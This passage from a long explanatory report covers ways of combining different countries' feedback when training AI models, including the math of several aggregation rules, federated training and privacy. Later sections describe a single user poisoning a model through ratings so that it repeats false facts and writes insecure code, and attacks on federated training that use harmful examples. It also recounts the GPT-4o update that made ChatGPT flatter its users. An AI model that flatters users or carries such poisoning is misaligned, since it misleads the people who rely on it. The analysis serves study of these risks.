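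The updates may also count as personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. By the same reasoning, an update from one person's phone could be personal data, and sending it from Germany to the United States would then fall under the EU's rules on international transfers. An update that combines millions of users is much more likely to qualify as anonymous. China might still restrict the export of an anonymous update, because its law limits exports of "important data" whether or not the data concern identifiable people.

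Many privacy disputes would remain even if the data never left its country. EU law requires a legal basis for using someone's data wherever the training takes place, and people keep their right to object. Moving OpenAI's processing to a server in Milan would not have satisfied the Italian regulator's 2023 order. Nor would local training have resolved the Irish regulator's concerns about Meta, which were mainly about whether the company could use Europeans' posts for training.

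## Rules for combining countries' preferences other than the average

Keeping feedback in each country still leaves the company to decide how several countries' preferences become one training signal. The formula it uses is its aggregation rule. Global averaging counts every comparison once. In the grandmother example, Country A supplies 60% of the comparisons, so Response D (the doctor should tell her) wins 52.9% of the pool. If the company counts the two countries equally instead, D's share is

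0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.440.

D now loses to Response F (the family should decide), winning only 44% of the comparisons. After training with the same KL penalty as before, the assistant gives F more than 99% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed in either country.

### Weighting by user, population or country

Leaving comparisons unweighted gives each country influence in proportion to the feedback it supplies, which roughly follows its share of users. The argument for this is that users bear the consequences of the assistant's answers. But use rises with income, so rich countries get more say. And if people in Country B dislike the answers and stop using the assistant, they supply fewer ratings, so the next version can suit them even less.

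The amount of data may also have little to do with the number of people. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a model to predict countries' survey answers and weights each country by the size of its dataset. Each entry in a dataset gives the share of people who chose one answer option to one question, so a country gains influence if pollsters asked more questions there.

Weighting by population counts people equally whether or not they use the product. The grandmother may never open a chatbot, but her treatment may depend on what one tells her grandchild. The data is hard to get, though. China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, and OpenAI doesn't operate in China, so it would have to estimate the preferences of China's 1.4 billion people from surveys or a few raters.

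Giving each country equal weight prevents large countries from outweighing small ones. It suits the view that norms belong to communities, and that a community's way of handling death matters no less because few people share it. But Iceland has about 400,000 people and India about 1.45 billion, so one Icelander would count as much as 3,600 Indians. If a country supplies only 100 ratings of a question, chance alone can easily shift its result by ten percentage points, and equal weighting gives that error as much influence as a result based on a million ratings. In 1946 the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed making each country's votes in a world assembly proportional to the square root of its population. Under this compromise, one Icelander would count as much as 60 Indians.

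Giving each country equal weight also makes the result depend on borders. If Country A split into two countries with the same preferences, its people would have two thirds of the weight, and D would win 59% of the comparisons. F would still have the higher average utility across the three countries, at 0.6 against 0.4. F's win under equal weights was therefore partly luck, because reweighting changes how much each country counts, but comparisons leave out much of how strongly people care.

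### The max-min rule

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, drop weights and look after whichever group is doing worst. Their method chooses the policy with the highest value of

(lowest average score of any group) − λ × KL(new policy, starting policy).

One alternative to averaging comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. When the rule is applied to groups, a group's size doesn't affect the result, but someone still has to decide what counts as a group.

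The method first learns a reward model for each group. If group membership is unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A company that had recorded annotators' countries could skip this sorting. At each step of policy training, the method finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

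Suppose the policy in the grandmother example answers D with probability p. Country A's average utility is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, and Country B's is 1 − p. Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.5, which gives both countries 0.5. Always answering F would give Country A 0.4 and Country B 1. Compared with that, max-min lowers Country B's average by 0.5 and raises Country A's by 0.1. Each family also gets only one answer, so half the families in each country get the one they like less.

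Max-min looks better over many questions, because a country's score is an average over all prompts, and it can lose on one and win on another. Suppose the positions are reversed on a second question, where Country A values the two answers at 1 and 0 and Country B values them at 0.4 and 0.6. The company can then always answer F about the grandmother and always give Country A's preferred answer to the second question. Both countries average 0.7 without a lottery.

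A similar-sounding rule scores each response by its lowest utility in any country. D scores 0, its utility in Country B, and F scores 0.4, its utility in Country A, so training favours F every time. Country A gets 0.4, less than under max-min, because the rule scores responses one at a time and so cannot favour a mixture of the two.

The response-by-response rule looks more sensible when we add Response G, which advises the family to ask her how much she wants to know. G's utilities are 0.5 in Country A and 0.7 in Country B, so its lowest is 0.5, and the rule always chooses it. Max-min would give G three quarters of the time and D the rest, leaving both countries with 0.525. Compared with always giving G, Country A gains 0.025 and Country B loses 0.175, a trade that few people would defend.

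Both rules compare one country's scores with another's, which makes sense only if the scores share a common scale. Reward models don't provide one, because their training depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting 1 from both of Country A's utilities wouldn't change how well they fit its comparisons, but it would make Country A the worst-served country whatever the assistant answered, so max-min would choose D every time. A company could set each country's score for a standard reply to zero, but the choice of reply would affect the result. Also, if one country gives every response the same very low score, neither rule has a basis for choosing, and a country can gain under both rules by exaggerating its displeasure.

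Chakraborty and colleagues tested max-min with simulated preferences. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, while max-min made them both. A review can easily be both, so the experiment shows how max-min handles a neglected preference more than how it handles conflicting norms.

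In a larger test, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences in each of three datasets. The team trained Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and measured how often each group preferred its answers to the original model's. Averaged over the three datasets, the win rates were:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
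| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the second group's improvement came from equal numbers alone, and max-min added about four points. Each dataset's win rate is based on 50 prompts, so a single judgement moves it by two points and the average in the table by about 0.7. Max-min also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models is resource-intensive.

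### A family of rules from minimum to maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that includes the average and the response-by-response minimum. If N groups give a response the scores r₁ to r_N, its combined score is

(1/α) × log((e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N))/N),

and at α = 0 it is the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, the combined score approaches the lowest score that any group gave. As α rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the highest. With the two countries counted equally, the grandmother example gives:

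| α | D | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus infinity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| −10 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Minus infinity | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

F scores highest until α drops below about −2.8, after which the compromise G does. D scores lower than F at every value of α because both its lower and its higher utility are below F's. The choice of α therefore matters most when some countries strongly favor one response and all of them find another tolerable.

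Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory. One is symmetry, meaning that swapping two groups' scores changes nothing. Another requires that a group with equal scores for two responses does not affect which of them ranks higher. Under a third, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement. Rules with positive α violate that principle because they rank unequal scores above equal ones with the same average.

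The axioms don't determine α, and the effect of a given α depends on the units of the scores. Scores from a fitted Bradley–Terry model equal β times the utilities, plus a constant. If β is 10, setting α to −1 on those scores has the same effect as setting it to −10 on utilities, and the winner changes from F to G. A company that retrained its reward models on more consistent raters could therefore change the balance between countries without changing α.

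### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, don't give responses individual scores. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

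This turns training into a game between two players who each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

The difference from ordinary RLHF is clearest when preferences form a cycle. Let Response H say that the doctor should break the news gradually over several visits. Three countries supply equal numbers of comparisons, and their people always choose the response they rank higher:

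| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | D | F | H |
| Country 2 | F | H | D |
| Country 3 | H | D | F |

D beats F in Countries 1 and 3, F beats H in Countries 1 and 2, and H beats D in Countries 2 and 3, each time by two thirds to one third. A policy that always answered D would therefore lose to one that always answered H, which would lose to one that always answered F, which would lose to the one that always answered D. Only a policy that chooses among the three with equal probability is not beaten by any other. Against it, each response is compared equally often with itself, the response it beats and the response it loses to, so it wins exactly half the time.

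An ordinary reward model gives D, F and H equal scores here, because each wins half its comparisons. But if Country 1 supplies slightly more of the comparisons than the others, 36% against 32% each, D's score becomes the highest, and a policy without a KL penalty answers D every time. The Nash equilibrium shifts only to 36% D, 28% F and 36% H. Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three types of people and argue that the equilibrium fits the diversity of their preferences better.

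With the lottery, though, the grandchild and the eldest uncle in a family can ask the same question and get opposite advice. The lottery also appears only when preferences form a cycle. With two responses, Nash learning is majority rule, so without a KL penalty it always answers D in the original pool and F if the countries count equally.

The original pool contains a cycle once G joins D and F, and the equilibrium is then to answer D 32% of the time, F 46% and G 22%. Its average utility is 0.54, less than the 0.58 from always answering G. However, adding paraphrases of F wouldn't change F's total probability, whereas it changed which answer the pooled reward model scored highest. Gölz and colleagues point out that Nash learning without a KL limit is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, whose worst-case distortion is as low as any method can guarantee.

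Finding the equilibrium is harder than raising a score, because a policy that keeps learning to beat its own latest version can cycle from D to H to F and back. Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy, and they prove that this converges if training can adjust each response's probability separately. They tested the method on text summarization. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, adds a correction, and applies the corrected method to language models.

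### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to preserve disagreement by training a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the grandmother example, a reward model that scores D higher could have a weight of 52.9%, and one that scores F higher a weight of 47.1%. The company would train a policy on each and, for each question, pick one at random with those probabilities. The assistant would then answer D about 53% of the time, compared with 91% under global averaging.

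A calibrated set of reward models can also represent the cycle between three countries, with one model for each country's ranking. No single reward model can represent this cycle, because it would have to score D above F, F above H and H above D.

The method requires only the split of votes on each pair, which many companies discard, and not anyone's country or identity. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but that a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the mean squared error below ε. In practice, they fit the first reward model to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, adjusting all the weights after every addition.

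They tested this on four datasets with reward models built from Llama 3 8B. People supplied the votes in three of the datasets, and models' scores stood in for votes in the fourth. Sets of two to four reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model that always sides with one response. Such a model is fairly easy to beat. When the split is 53–47 in favor of D, always siding with D misses the true share by 47 points, whereas an ordinary reward model can express the split through the gap between its scores. The benefit of a calibrated set comes later, during policy training, because ordinary training widens that gap and sampling from the set does not.

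Besides sampling from the set, a company could show users several answers, merge them into one, or pick the policy that best fits a user's stated preference. Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested questions. Many different sets can fit the same votes, so a reward model in the set may not represent the views of any actual country.

The table below compares the rules on the original example with only D and F. The first two rows include the KL penalty at λ = 0.05, and the others omit it.

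| Rule | How often it answers D | Utility in A | Utility in B | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global averaging | 91% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Countries counted equally | 1% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score of each response | 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Nash learning, original pool | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Calibrated set, sampled | 53% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

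### Experiments with countries as groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki have tried several rules in their federated system, where each country scores how well the server's model predicts its answers to the Pew surveys. Pew didn't ask every question in every country, so a small model called PluralLLM fills the gaps. It uses a sample of a country's known answers to predict how people there would split among the options of another question.

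Srewa and colleagues trained PluralLLM by federated averaging on 60% of the groups and tested it on the rest. Its predictions scored about 4% higher than those of a centrally trained version, and it converged in 46% fewer rounds. But each of its rounds included six passes of local training, compared with one pass in the central version, so it didn't necessarily use less computation.

Srewa and colleagues (December 2025) compared four ways of combining countries' scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and a new adaptive rule. In their main experiments, the server's model wrote either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options, and each country returned a score for how closely this matched PluralLLM's prediction for its people. They combined the scores for each response separately, so their minimum rule differs from the max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues.

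The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that have done badly so far. In the version that Srewa and colleagues published in April 2026 under the name APPA, each country has a running record h, made up of 80% of its previous record and 20% of its latest average score. Its weight is proportional to e^((1 − h)/T), where the temperature T is 0.1. For records of 0.9 and 0.7, this gives e¹ = 2.7 and e³ = 20.1, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The combined score is then

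log(average over countries of e^(weight × score)).

With many countries, every weight tends to be small, and this formula behaves almost like a weighted average. In the two-country grandmother example, it favours F until Country A's record falls about 0.13 below Country B's, and then it favours D. Over time this should keep either country from falling far behind. But the formula doesn't always help the lagging country, because, like Park's rules with positive α, it also favours countries that already like a response. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the extra influence for lagging groups is "not guaranteed for every rollout" (each response the model writes in training).

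The server goes back to the plain average when a fairness index is above a threshold. To calculate the index, the researchers divide the standard deviation of the countries' scores by their mean for each question, which gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), and then average 1/(1 + CoV²) over all questions. The index equals 1 when all countries give identical scores.

In the December study the threshold was 0.9, which is the index for two countries with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Srewa and colleagues recommend two measures of closeness for predicted probabilities. On these, the index was already 0.98 and 0.97 before any reinforcement learning, both above the threshold. The adaptive rule was therefore probably the same as the plain average for most or all of that training, and the two rules produced the same figures on most measures.

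The differences were larger for rankings, though still modest. Using a Borda score, which gives more credit for placing a country's top options correctly, the study's one model, Gemma 2 2B, achieved:

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Plain averaging did best for the worst-served country. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's result for that country, but in its table 0.61 is the average over countries.

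### What APPA improved

For APPA, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three models. These are the scores of the worst-served country, where the starting model has already learned to imitate the most common answers:

| Task | Model | Starting model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Probabilities | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
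| Probabilities | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Rankings | Gemma 2 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Rankings | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Rankings | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

APPA comes first in every row and also had the highest average over countries in all six cases. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group, is the gap between 0.359 and 0.461 for Gemma's rankings. That comparison makes APPA look better because Gemma had already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before learning to imitate common answers. APPA ended only 6% above the model the researchers had downloaded.

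The results are less consistent on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions where the groups are demographic, such as Protestants or people in the South. The minimum rule gave Qwen a higher average score on probabilities than APPA did, 0.823 against 0.780. It also did slightly better than APPA for the worst-off group on rankings, with both Llama and Qwen.

Some of these gaps may come from how well each training run went. Averaging left Qwen's worst-served country below where it started. The minimum rule is meant to protect groups that do badly, but for Gemma's and Llama's probabilities it left the worst-served country slightly worse off than averaging did. This may be partly because the rule uses the least satisfied country on each question, while the table reports the country with the lowest average over all questions. The results have no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much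 another run would change them. All three models are also very small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion weights.

The fairness index is a weak test because it is highest when countries' scores are equal, even if those scores are low. In the grandmother example, F gives Country A 0.4 and Country B 1, for an index of 0.84. A useless reply that both countries value at 0.1 has a perfect index of 1. The worst-served country's own score is more informative, since it is 0.4 for F and only 0.1 for the useless reply.

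Even that score can be high for every country when their answers conflict. On the survey question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. A model that predicts 62% for all three countries is off by 21 percentage points for both Americans and Russians. But by APPA's main measure for countries, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual shares, it still scores 0.97 for the United States, 0.99 for Turkey and 0.96 for Russia. The fairness index is above 0.999, so the server would treat the countries as equally well served and use the plain average.

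Srewa and colleagues use PluralLLM both to train the model and to grade it, treating its predictions as each country's true opinions. If PluralLLM predicts answers for Nigerians that are too close to those of Americans, a model that repeats the mistake gets a better score. Comparing the trained model's answers with actual survey answers, on the questions Pew asked in each country, would reveal such errors.

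Compromise is also easier on this task than in most norm conflicts. Srewa and colleagues concede that the Pew questions may be easy to reconcile across groups, and they suggest testing on more conflicting preferences. A prediction can lie halfway between two countries' answers and score fairly well against both. But the grandchild who asks what the doctor should do needs a recommendation, and telling them that 62% of people favour telling her doesn't provide one.

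## Dishonest feedback, and defences that can silence minorities

All the rules for combining preferences work as intended only if people report their true preferences. Suppose two countries score a response 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 0.45, and a rival response, which the second country prefers, averages 0.4. If the second country reports 0 instead of 0.3, the first response's average falls to 0.3 and the rival wins. The first country can retaliate by reporting 1, which raises the average to 0.5, but the scores are then a poor measure of what either country wants.

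Comparisons leave less room for exaggeration, because a rater can only pick one response or the other. But people with a mild preference can still exaggerate it by choosing the same response every time. In the grandmother example, Country A's users honestly choose D (tell her) 88% of the time. If they always chose it, D's share of the pool would rise from 52.9% to 60%, and the trained assistant would answer D more than 99.9% of the time instead of 91%. Country B's users already choose F (let the family decide) almost every time, so they can't counter this by exaggerating too.

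With three or more responses, raters can also bury a rival by ranking it lower than they honestly would. Pooled training approximates Borda count. In the earlier example of that rule, x wins because 45% of people rank it first and y last, while the other 55% rank y first and x second. If the 55% falsely put x last, y wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Most people who tap a thumb icon probably don't know the rule, but an organized group could work it out.

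### What honesty costs

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods based on averages and on max-min lack this property. In the paper's example for averaging, Response a gives each of two raters a utility of 0.5, while Response b gives the first rater 0.75 and the second nothing. Response a has the higher total and should win. But if the first rater pretends to dislike a feature of Response a that he doesn't care about, his reported score for it falls to 0 and Response b wins. He gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce the raters' average utility to almost nothing.

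Any strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards raters for lying, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility when there are k raters, or a tenth when there are ten. The proof builds on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. By that theorem, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two options fixed in advance. Average utility can be low either way, because the voter may disagree with everyone else and the two options may both be bad.

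Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate honesty, using medians. If three countries score a response 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the median is 0.5, and the third country gains nothing by reporting 0. Their method fits a separate reward function to each rater and takes the median of each weight across raters. It then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each rater supplies more comparisons, and with many raters the policy approaches the best average utility.

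These guarantees assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is unlikely to hold for a language model. The guarantee on average utility also requires the median to be close to the average, which it isn't in the grandmother example. If 60% of the raters come from Country A, the median rater mildly prefers D, so the method always selects D, however strongly raters from Country B object.

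*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* removes the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which response each person prefers on each question. The paper proves that the resulting loss of average utility has no upper limit, because a small group with very strong preferences can be outvoted by a nearly indifferent majority. In four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 Community Alignment raters, that pattern was uncommon and the loss was limited. Some of these raters were still worse off than if the model had answered at random.

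Another approach, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proposes, is to pay people so that honesty is their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a company could hardly pay everyone who rates a reply.

Even when raters are honest, the company can skew the result by choosing who judges what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past answers to decide which items they would judge, without changing how many items each person judged or how many judgements each item received. In experiments on chatbot safety and on hazards in videos, the choice of assignments changed the learned scores and decisions. A company could, for instance, send questions about terminal diagnoses mainly to raters who favour telling the patient.

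### One user's ratings, everyone's answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user, with access only to prompts and ratings, could change what a model tells everyone. Companies often assume that a large pool of raters prevents this by diluting any one person's bad ratings. After a few hundred hostile interactions, the model repeated false facts, made up financial news and wrote insecure code. Its general abilities hardly changed, so a company that checked only standard benchmarks would probably miss the problem.

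The experiments used models with 7 billion weights, and in one set a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. One person would supply a far smaller share of the ratings for a commercial assistant. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. If so, a bigger pool gives less protection than companies expect. The team tested facts and code, not norms, so it is unknown how easily one person could change an assistant's advice to families.

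### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Approval ratings can also change a model for everyone without anybody lying. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in live tests liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before deployment. It launched the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

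The live tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies, and how much people used the product. They were a poor check on training that also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, because a flattering reply would do well in both.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that one default personality can't suit every preference. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to explore more democratic ways of collecting feedback from different cultures. It also said that behaviour problems would in future block a launch even when live tests looked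 good. OpenAI didn't report which countries the ratings came from, so outsiders can't tell whether a few countries with heavy use drove the change.

### Averages that discard unusual clients

In federated training, the server can't inspect the feedback behind an update, so researchers have designed ways of combining updates that limit the damage from dishonest clients. A trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. A median takes the middle value of each weight. Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

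Suppose that ten countries score a response as follows:

0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.10, 0.10

Perhaps people in the last two countries really do find the response offensive, and the true average is 0.50. Or perhaps they value it at 0.60 like everyone else, someone has tampered with their reports, and the true average is 0.60. The server receives the same ten numbers either way:

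| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 0.59 |
| Median | 0.595 |
| Krum, allowing for two attackers | 0.60 |

The plain average is right if the two countries are sincere, and the other rules are right or nearly right if they aren't. A better formula can't solve this, because any rule that ignores two liars who report 0.10 must also ignore two honest countries that report it. If a rival response scores 0.55 everywhere, the choice of rule decides which response wins. A careful attacker can also avoid being ignored by reporting 0.57. *Fairis* (2026) explains that these defences rely on malicious updates being outliers, so they miss attacks designed to stay within the normal range.

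*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed the harm to minorities in an early experiment with no attackers. Twenty clients trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. Accuracy was 98.75% with plain averaging, but 90% and 80% with two defences, Krum and the median. The models trained with these defences had learned only the two or three most common digits. When five of 25 clients were attackers who copied an honest client, accuracy was 93% with plain averaging and 37% with Krum.

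Filters also interfere with one way of helping the worst-served clients, which is to enlarge their updates, because a filter that rejects large updates will then reject theirs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FUSE* on three image datasets and one of news articles. The filter rejected 22% to 36% of the honest updates from the worst-served fifth of clients, and up to 92% under one attack. Their own method rejected at most 10% on average, though 68% under one attack on the news data. It relies on a small set of trusted examples with correct labels. That works for digits, but in a norm conflict, whoever chose the trusted answers about the grandmother would already have decided which norm was correct.

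Robust averages may not stop attackers from damaging a language model. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of clients supplying harmful examples. The attack cut the model's safety score from 75.8 out of 100 to 14.8. A trimmed mean lowered it further, to 11.4, and a variant of Krum raised it only to 20.6. Their own detector, trained beforehand on labelled examples of good and bad updates, raised it to 77.1. Most people agree on what counts as bad in that test, but if the labels came from one country, the detector could learn to treat another country's norms as an attack.

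Many researchers avoid the problem of telling attackers from honest clients who differ. *LEAN* (2026), for example, adapts models across clients with different data but assumes that every client is honest.

### How privacy protection affects small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's or client's data can change the trained model. In a typical version, the server or the clients shrink every update that exceeds a set size (clipping), sum the updates, and then add random noise. Clipping and noise can both weaken a small group's influence.

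Suppose that 90 clients each push a weight up by 0.5, and ten clients, whom the model serves badly, each push it down by 6. The total is −15, so the weight falls. If each client's push is capped at 1, the ten clients can push down by only 10 in total while the others still push up by 45, so the weight rises. If noise with a standard deviation of 15 is then added, the majority's push is still three times the size of the noise. But on a weight that only the ten clients affect, their combined push of 10 is smaller than the noise.

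Whom the guarantee covers also matters. If it covers individuals, a norm shared by 100,000 Icelanders can survive, because their feedback all pushes the model in the same direction. If it treats each country as a single client, it limits how much Iceland as a whole can change the model, and the noise is meant to hide any norm found only in Iceland.

The evidence on smaller models is mixed. As *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) recounts, researchers reported in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others, for example for women more than men. Others replied in 2023 that much of the gap came from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. Modelling each group separately doesn't reliably help. In tests on synthetic data, *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that separate modelling generally reduced disparities but disadvantaged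 the minority under strict privacy, because a small group's signal is weaker relative to the noise.

Small groups also have more to gain from privacy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) audited a model trained on coloured digits and measured a leakage of 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one. Models memorize unusual examples more easily, so people with rare views are the easiest to expose.

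Recent tests on language models don't settle what happens to a small country's norms:

- *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) found that privacy lowered average scores on two general benchmarks by about 4–5% across seven federated methods, with a larger drop on a test of commonsense reasoning.
- *FedMentor* (2025) trained models on mental-health conversations from three sources. Removing either its separate privacy settings for each source or its adaptive noise widened the gaps between clients, but the study didn't check demographic or language groups.
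- *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found fewer stereotypes when it scored sentences, but no consistent improvement when models wrote text or answered questions.

A direct test would be to train a model on ratings from several countries, with and without privacy noise, and compare how well each version predicts the choices of raters from the smallest country.

### Alternatives to filtering opinions

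A company could verify who is giving feedback without filtering what they say. If every account belonged to a different person, one person couldn't pose as a thousand users from Iceland. But verification wouldn't stop real people from lying, and it could frighten off users in countries where expressing an opinion is dangerous. Evidence that it would improve training is hard to find. The closest work, *Users as Annotators* (2025), checks the quality of feedback instead, using performance gaps between models to decide how much weight to give unvetted users' comparisons. If the supposedly weaker model happened to give the answer that a user's culture prefers, a method like this could treat the user's choice as careless and give it too little weight.

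Clustering clients before trimming would compare the two dissenting countries with each other instead of with the other eight, so both would survive the filter. Some federated methods, such as FedBiscuit, already group clients with similar preferences. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) describes this as a response to the risk that a single evaluator is wrong for every client. But two fake clients that agree with each other would also survive the filter, and an honest country can't outvote a dishonest one in a cluster of two.

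Karimireddy and colleagues propose the opposite, averaging clients' inputs in small random groups before applying a median or Krum. This makes the inputs more alike, so the defence is less likely to ignore the same clients every time. In the ten-country example, though, random pairing wouldn't help under the median, because at least three of the five pairs would contain neither dissenting country. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping doesn't guarantee any improvement in the worst case and can multiply the share of inputs that attackers control.

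Capping each client's influence has better experimental support. Karimireddy and colleagues start from an estimate of the average and let each client move it only a limited distance. If the estimate is 0.60 and the limit is 0.2, the two countries that report 0.10 bring the combined score down to 0.56. A sincere minority still affects the score, and an attacker can do only limited damage. In the digit experiment, models trained this way reached 98.78% accuracy without attackers and 91.5% when a fifth of the clients were attackers copying an honest one.

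Like clipping for privacy, the cap has the drawback of discarding part of a strong preference. It also works only if people can't open extra accounts, so a company would need to check identities. A limit on ratings per person would make it harder for one user to supply the hundreds of interactions in Hillel's experiments, but it wouldn't stop a government from asking a million real citizens to rate replies the way it wants.

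## Fine-tuning a separate version for each region

If Countries A and B each had their own version of the assistant, trained only on local feedback, Country A's version would almost always answer D (tell the grandmother her diagnosis) and Country B's would almost always answer F (let the family decide). Average utility would rise from 0.39 under global averaging to 0.76, the same as with a shared assistant that always knew the user's country. Separate versions would also stop an organized group in one country from changing the other's answers, though the group could sway its own country's answers more easily because they would depend on a smaller pool of feedback.

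The price is that each version learns from less feedback, and the company has to build, test and update many models instead of one.

### Making a regional version

The most thorough method is full fine-tuning, which continues training all of the base model's weights on the region's data. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Training it usually takes about eight times as much memory, because the computer also has to track how each weight is changing. Storing 50 such versions is cheap, but running them isn't, because each needs its own servers, even in a country that sends few questions.

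An adapter for each region takes far less memory than a full copy of the model. A matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 weights holds 64 million numbers, while an adapter made of two smaller matrices, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, holds 256,000, or 0.4% as many. One server can keep the base model in memory and apply the Estonian adapter to one request and the Thai adapter to the next.

A company can also train a regional reward model. It can then use the reward model's scores to train a regional version of the AI model, or leave the AI model unchanged, have it write several answers to each question, and show the user the one that scores highest. Choosing among 16 answers requires no further training, but generating each reply takes about 16 times as much computation.

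Merging combines versions that already exist by adding up their changes to the base:

merged weights = base + a × (version 1 − base) + b × (version 2 − base).

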